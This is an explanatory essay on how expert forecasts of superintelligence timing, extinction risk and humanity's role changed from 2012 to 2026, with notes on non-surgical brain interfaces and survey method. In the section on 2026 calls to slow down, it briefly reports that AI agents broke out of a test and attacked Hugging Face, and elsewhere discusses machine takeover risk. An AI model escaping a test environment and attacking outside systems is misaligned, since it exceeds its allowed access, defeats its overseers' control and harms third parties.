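Few healthy people will have brain surgery to use a chatbot, so companies that want to sell to them are looking for other ways to connect to the brain. Altman's company, Merge Labs, announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in funding. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s plan to put AI inside our minds* (Waite, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the largest investment. Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to carry information in and out of the brain with ultrasound. It says it aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence and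 "maximise human ability".

Ultrasound can reveal brain activity indirectly, because busy areas draw more blood. Whitney Griggs and colleagues used ultrasound images of monkeys' brains to predict, better than by chance, which of up to eight directions an animal intended to move in. They took the images through an opening in the skull, since bone weakens and distorts the sound. Blood flow also lags behind the neurons by a second or more, which would slow tasks such as typing. Molecules that respond directly to neurons might avoid the delay, but they would first have to be delivered safely into a human brain and shown to work there. Merge Labs has announced this goal but has not yet demonstrated such a device in people.

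Subsense, the company Kurzweil now advises, is at an even earlier stage. People would inhale nanoparticles, and magnetic coils in a cap would control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed at its launch event for Kurzweil was a non-working mock-up. Subsense hopes to sell a medical product first and a consumer one later. At the event, Kurzweil said he ultimately wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain.

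Published results from systems that don't require surgery come mainly from brain scanners. Meta trained a system called Brain2Qwerty v2 on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each spent ten hours typing in a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields. *MEG-XL* describes a way to reduce the recording time needed from each new person by first training on long stretches of other people's data. In one comparison, this cut the time from 50 hours to one. These scanners normally need a shielded room, because the brain's magnetic field is far weaker than the earth's. Meta's volunteers were moving their fingers as they typed, so the experiment does not show how well the system would work for someone who tries to type but cannot move their fingers.

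## 2012–2026: how surveys and commentators changed their predictions

Researchers have asked experts many times when superintelligence will arrive and fairly often how dangerous it will be, but hardly ever what part people will have once it exists. The claim that opinion went from fear to integration mixes up these three questions, and whether opinion has moved at all depends on which one is meant. If it has moved towards merging since 2012, results from implants can't be the reason, because no implant has yet helped a healthy person keep up with a machine.

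### When experts expect machines to match people

In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The organisers did not publish these answers, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and then ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

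Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. They also asked about something closer to superintelligence, a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, and the median respondent gave it a 75% chance of existing within 30 years of the first milestone. Among the 100 most cited AI authors, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050, and the median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that milestone was 50%. Someone who held both views would give superintelligence at least a one in four chance by 2080.

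The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. She has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, with nearly identical wording each time. Her definition is much more demanding because it requires that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

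| Asked in | Respondents | The machine must be able to do | Year of a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | the same | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | the same | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | the same | 2042 | 18 |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom and the rest from AI Impacts, so the apparent 21-year delay between the first two rows doesn't show that anyone became more cautious. The later rows are comparable with each other. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fullest account of the last round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, more than 18 months after the respondents answered.

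The predicted date hardly moved before 2022. Another group of researchers surveyed the field in late 2019 and got a date of 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but so few responded that this could be chance. The AI Impacts date moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. These recent changes don't fit the old joke that the machine is always 25 years away, because the date would then get one year later every year.

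In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute got a later date from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups answered on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100, to which each gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the even-odds date is around 2057.

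That doesn't mean experts had grown more sceptical since 2024, because the institute asked different people about a different machine, which had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The institute also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This shift is small, since about three quarters of the participants moved by less than one level, but it is in the same direction as the AI Impacts series.

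Two other forecasts moved later for a time. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, the date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a set of tests that includes a long conversation with human judges and the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. Developers have little reason to put one system through all these tests, so the predicted date can move later even while AI improves. The AI Futures Project, which became well known for its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, moved its dates into the 2030s later that year. In April 2026 it moved them earlier after finding that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months.

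### How wording and selection change the date

In the same surveys, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation instead of every task. In 2023 the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and in 2024 they were 2042 and 2098. The dates should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but they were 56 to 69 years apart. That gap is much larger than the 19 years by which the date for tasks moved over eight years of progress in AI.

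Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, could not explain the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to miss when thinking about "every task". They may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, although they were told to ignore this.

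AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. In 2023 the first method gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second within 34. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so AI Impacts averages them. But even 34 years was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022, and the predicted date for occupations also moved earlier in both later surveys. The surveys are therefore much better evidence of how opinion has moved than of when high-level machine intelligence will exist.

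A survey's result also depends on whether it reports the median or the mean. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2040 but the mean is 2133, because the one very late answer raises it. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and the median answer was 2040 while the mean was 2081.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on building general intelligence and might be expected to think it was near. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society about superintelligence. Eighty replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. None expected superintelligence within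 10 years, two thirds thought it would take more than 25, and a quarter said it would never happen.

Predictions can differ widely when surveys define AGI differently and question different groups of researchers. In a poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such a system already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. A few months earlier, the median member of another group had put AGI in 2050. Just over half of the Cybernews respondents thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery.

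Some of the forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their combined answer was 27 years. Three years later, Alpöge proved one of those problems, the Riemann Hypothesis, with Claude. He steered the work, so a strict judge might say that AI hasn't done it alone yet, but the researchers clearly expected a much longer wait.

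The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have made a similar mistake over a shorter period. In April and May 2026, it predicted the length of the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. While the survey was still open, and more than seven months before the end of the year, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Two examples, from software and mathematics, don't show that forecasts for every kind of task are too late. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also predicted that AI would take 17 years to be able to wire a new house, and no robot has yet shown that forecast to be too late.

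### How dangerous they think it is

Researchers have worried about a machine takeover for at least fifty years. Around 1972, Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered thought the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few overwhelming.

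Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an existential catastrophe at 18% on average. The average was 24% among people from the conferences on general intelligence and 8% among the most cited authors. The two groups' predicted dates differed by only ten years, so the choice of respondents affected the answer about danger much more than the answer about timing.

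In the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. By December 2024 it was 10% on the general question, which covers extinction and any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of people. The rise may reflect only a small change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers. In 2024, 51% of respondents chose 10% or more, so if two in every hundred had chosen 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. In 2023, the share choosing 10% or more was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

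The spread of answers is more striking than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. In November 2026 a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of such a catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%, while others thought the evidence for the risk was very weak or that nobody knew enough to say.

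Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. The share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 95%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Grace, in *FAQ*, gives good reasons to expect less bias than those extremes imply. The invitations didn't mention risk, and 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else. She still treats the numbers as rough guesses. *Portfolio* adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find researchers.

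In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can believe there is some chance of an existential catastrophe and still worry more about other things.

The same probability can also refer to very different events. The median researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of power, with no deadline. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an estimate by more than 270 experts of a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if safeguards don't improve, but it defines "catastrophic" as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. In September 2026, Hinton gave a 10% chance that every human being would die within a decade.

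### The calls to slow down in 2026

Renewed fear of AI in 2026 suggests that opinion had not been moving steadily from fear to integration. According to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, people who predict catastrophe had appeared to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention turned to AI's economic promise and costs. That changed in the summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face.

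On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC that this did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

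Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He asked for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei.

Critics objected to the warnings more than to the evaluators. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that a machine could easily make a virus that would kill everyone, because so many steps have to go right in order. Xing's objection is stronger because it can be tested, for example by measuring how much AI helps people in a laboratory.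 Khlaaf is right that nobody can safely test a prediction of extinction, but the same is true of predictions that it won't happen.

By October 2025, 53% of American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to a YouGov survey cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a Politico poll taken over the three days after Amodei's essay, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Researchers had been more evenly divided in the December 2024 survey, in which 34% said they would be most hopeful about faster development over the next five years, 34% about slower development, and 29% about development at the current speed.

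AI researchers may since have become more cautious. Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) seems to describe the same poll and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The poll is only weak evidence of a change, because it had 103 respondents and its question differed from the earlier one. Nearly half of the respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

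### What part they expect people to have

No regular survey of AI researchers has asked whether people will merge with machines. The nearest thing in Müller and Bostrom's survey was a list of research approaches that might help produce high-level machine intelligence, which included whole brain emulation, the technology needed for uploading. Among respondents from the general intelligence conferences, 46% chose it, but none of the most cited AI authors did.

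The American public became less keen on brain implants. In 2016, the Pew Research Center found that 32% of adults would want an implant that improved a healthy person's concentration and ability to process information. When it asked a similar question in 2021, 20% wanted one. The wording changed between the two surveys, so the drop may be smaller than it looks, but the results don't show growing support for merging with machines. Both surveys took place before Neuralink had put an implant in anyone.

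People are much happier to use AI as a tool. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, although most of the public thought AI might destroy humanity. Using a chatbot at work doesn't show that someone expects to keep up with superintelligence, even if it could be seen as a form of integration.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public how 20 years of AI would change people's own abilities. Among experts, 73% thought people would get better at solving problems and 58% thought they would get better at making difficult decisions. Among the public, 37% thought people would get better at making difficult decisions and 39% thought they would get worse. About two thirds of each group thought people would get worse at forming meaningful relationships.

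Elon University in North Carolina, which has collected experts' written predictions for more than two decades, got similar answers from less famous specialists. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *research methodologies* (2024) describes how the university paired such predictions with a national opinion poll for its reports on AI in 2040. In its 2025 report, *Being Human in 2035*, about 300 experts considered how AI would affect 12 human traits. More of them expected harm than benefit for nine, including empathy and the capacity for deep thought. The exceptions were curiosity and learning, decision-making and problem-solving, and creativity. The experts volunteered to write essays and aren't a random sample, so the counts matter less than the distinction they drew. Many expected people to become better problem-solvers but worse companions, which matches neither the prediction that AI will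 make people obsolete nor the prediction that people will merge with machines.

### Eight people on the record

A person's dated statements can show a change of mind more clearly than surveys can. The table covers eight of the best-known commentators.

| | When | How dangerous | What part for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years or more (before 2023); 5 to 20 years (2023) | Left Google to warn people (2023); a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is "not unreasonable" (2026) | In the care of machines with "maternal instincts" (2025) |
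| Kurzweil | Human level in 2029, Singularity in 2045 (2005, repeated 2024) | Serious but manageable (2005) | Merged with machines (2001–2026) |
| Altman | Most people's guesses run from 2025 to 2075 (2017); "the takeoff has started" (2025) | Probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence (2015); supports pacing development (2026) | Merged with AI (2017); users of tools that "augment and elevate people" (2026) |
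| Musk | Within five years (2020); by the end of 2026 or 2027 (2026) | "Summoning the demon" (2014); signed a call for a pause (2023); supports pacing (2026) | Keeping up by means of implants (2016–2026) |
| Brooks | Robots develop over 20 to 40 years (2002); one as intelligent as a dog in 2048 (2018) | Little danger (2002); AI is "a tool, not a threat" (2014) | Part machine (2000); users of tools (2014) |
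| Amodei | Possibly as early as 2026 (2024) | 10% to 25% chance of disaster (2023); 25% (2025); asks for a slower pace (2026) | Living with far faster science, and finding meaning outside paid work (2024) |
| LeCun | Not with language models alone (2022–2026) | Fear of extinction is "preposterously ridiculous" (2023) | In charge of clever AI assistants (2024) |
| Marcus | Offered to bet Musk that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029 (2022) | Worried about misuse; signed the call for a pause (2023) | No clear forecast |

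The dates column comes closest to showing a common shift. Hinton cut decades from his forecast in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, said in a TED talk that he had expected AI of this kind to take decades or centuries and now thought it might take only a few years. Altman and Amodei describe developments that most researchers in 2016 expected in the second half of the century as current or imminent. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029, which no longer looks eccentric because other people's dates have moved towards it.

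Musk and Brooks are exceptions. Musk's 2020 forecast ran out in 2025, and he has moved his date later while keeping it a year or two away. Brooks has become more sceptical, and in 2018 he began publishing dated predictions and scoring them every New Year's Day. He did not expect to live to see a robot that understood people as well as a six-year-old does, by which he meant not before 2050. Few other forecasters have made their predictions so easy to check. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

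The danger column has no such pattern. Hinton became much more worried, while LeCun has dismissed the danger throughout. Musk was as alarmed in 2014 as he is now. Altman came closest to moving from fear to integration, but he reversed course in 2026. His *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) was far more cheerful than his 2015 blog post, yet within 15 months he was agreeing with Amodei about slowing down.

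These people also disagreed about merging. Kurzweil and Musk favoured it from the start. Brooks stopped predicting it, and Hawking had stopped recommending it by 2014. Altman now talks more about tools, but in his 2025 essay he still expected some people to "plug in", and Merge Labs is working towards that. His two positions are easier to reconcile if he means that everyone can use the tools now and that people who want to merge can do so later.

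Hinton's proposal is the most unusual of the eight. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to build machines that care about people as mothers care about their babies, instead of trying to keep machines submissive. But mothers evolved that instinct because babies carry their genes, and machines have no such reason to care whether people survive. Developers would have to create the instinct by training, and Hinton said he didn't know how. Under his scheme, machines would look after people instead of replacing them or merging with them. People's position would be a little like that of the horses and dogs in Butler's comparison, though they would have better reason to trust their keepers.

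### Why people change what they say

New evidence is the best explanation for the earlier dates. The AI Impacts forecast moved after the release of systems that surprised researchers, and most of the thousands of people surveyed had nothing to sell. Hinton resigned from his job before he spoke out. Forecasters also now have evidence about machines doing AI research, which nobody had in 2016. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of their own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously", but notes that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging that experienced researchers can do in hours or days.

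Evidence explains the statements about danger less well, because people who have seen the same systems still disagree. Hinton and LeCun have both studied neural networks for decades and drawn opposite conclusions. They disagree partly about whether present methods lead to superintelligence. If LeCun is right that these methods don't, the danger is further off, and developers can deal with it once they know what the machines will look like.

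Commercial interest could encourage or discourage warnings from the heads of AI companies. When they warn that their product might end the world, they also tell investors how powerful it is, and rules that large companies can afford might keep out small ones. But Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money if carried out. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could simply stop. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports both his view and the advice of Google DeepMind's Mary Phuong that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

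Anthropic didn't stop. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that by November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged. Amodei could answer that if one company stops alone, someone less careful will take the lead, as Vinge argued in 1993. That may be right, but it makes his essay weak evidence that he is willing to give anything up. The essay is stronger evidence that he thinks the danger is close, because a company that wanted only to reassure its customers would probably not have published it.

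Speakers also adjust their predictions to their audience. In 2015 Altman was writing for readers of his personal blog. By 2025 he ran a company with hundreds of millions of users, who presumably prefer to hear that the singularity will be gentle. Coxon says executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private, but this is only his account, and outsiders can't check it.

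Choosing whom to quote can make predictions seem to have changed even if nobody has changed their mind. Irving and Phuong spoke in a video interview series by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that largely agrees with Coxon. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 expect a catastrophe. If half of the worried employees agree to an interview and only 5% of the others do, the interviewers will meet 50 worried people and 45 unworried ones. Viewers would conclude that most of the staff expect a catastrophe, although only 10% do. In the same way, a conference on brain implants could make merging with machines look more popular than it is.
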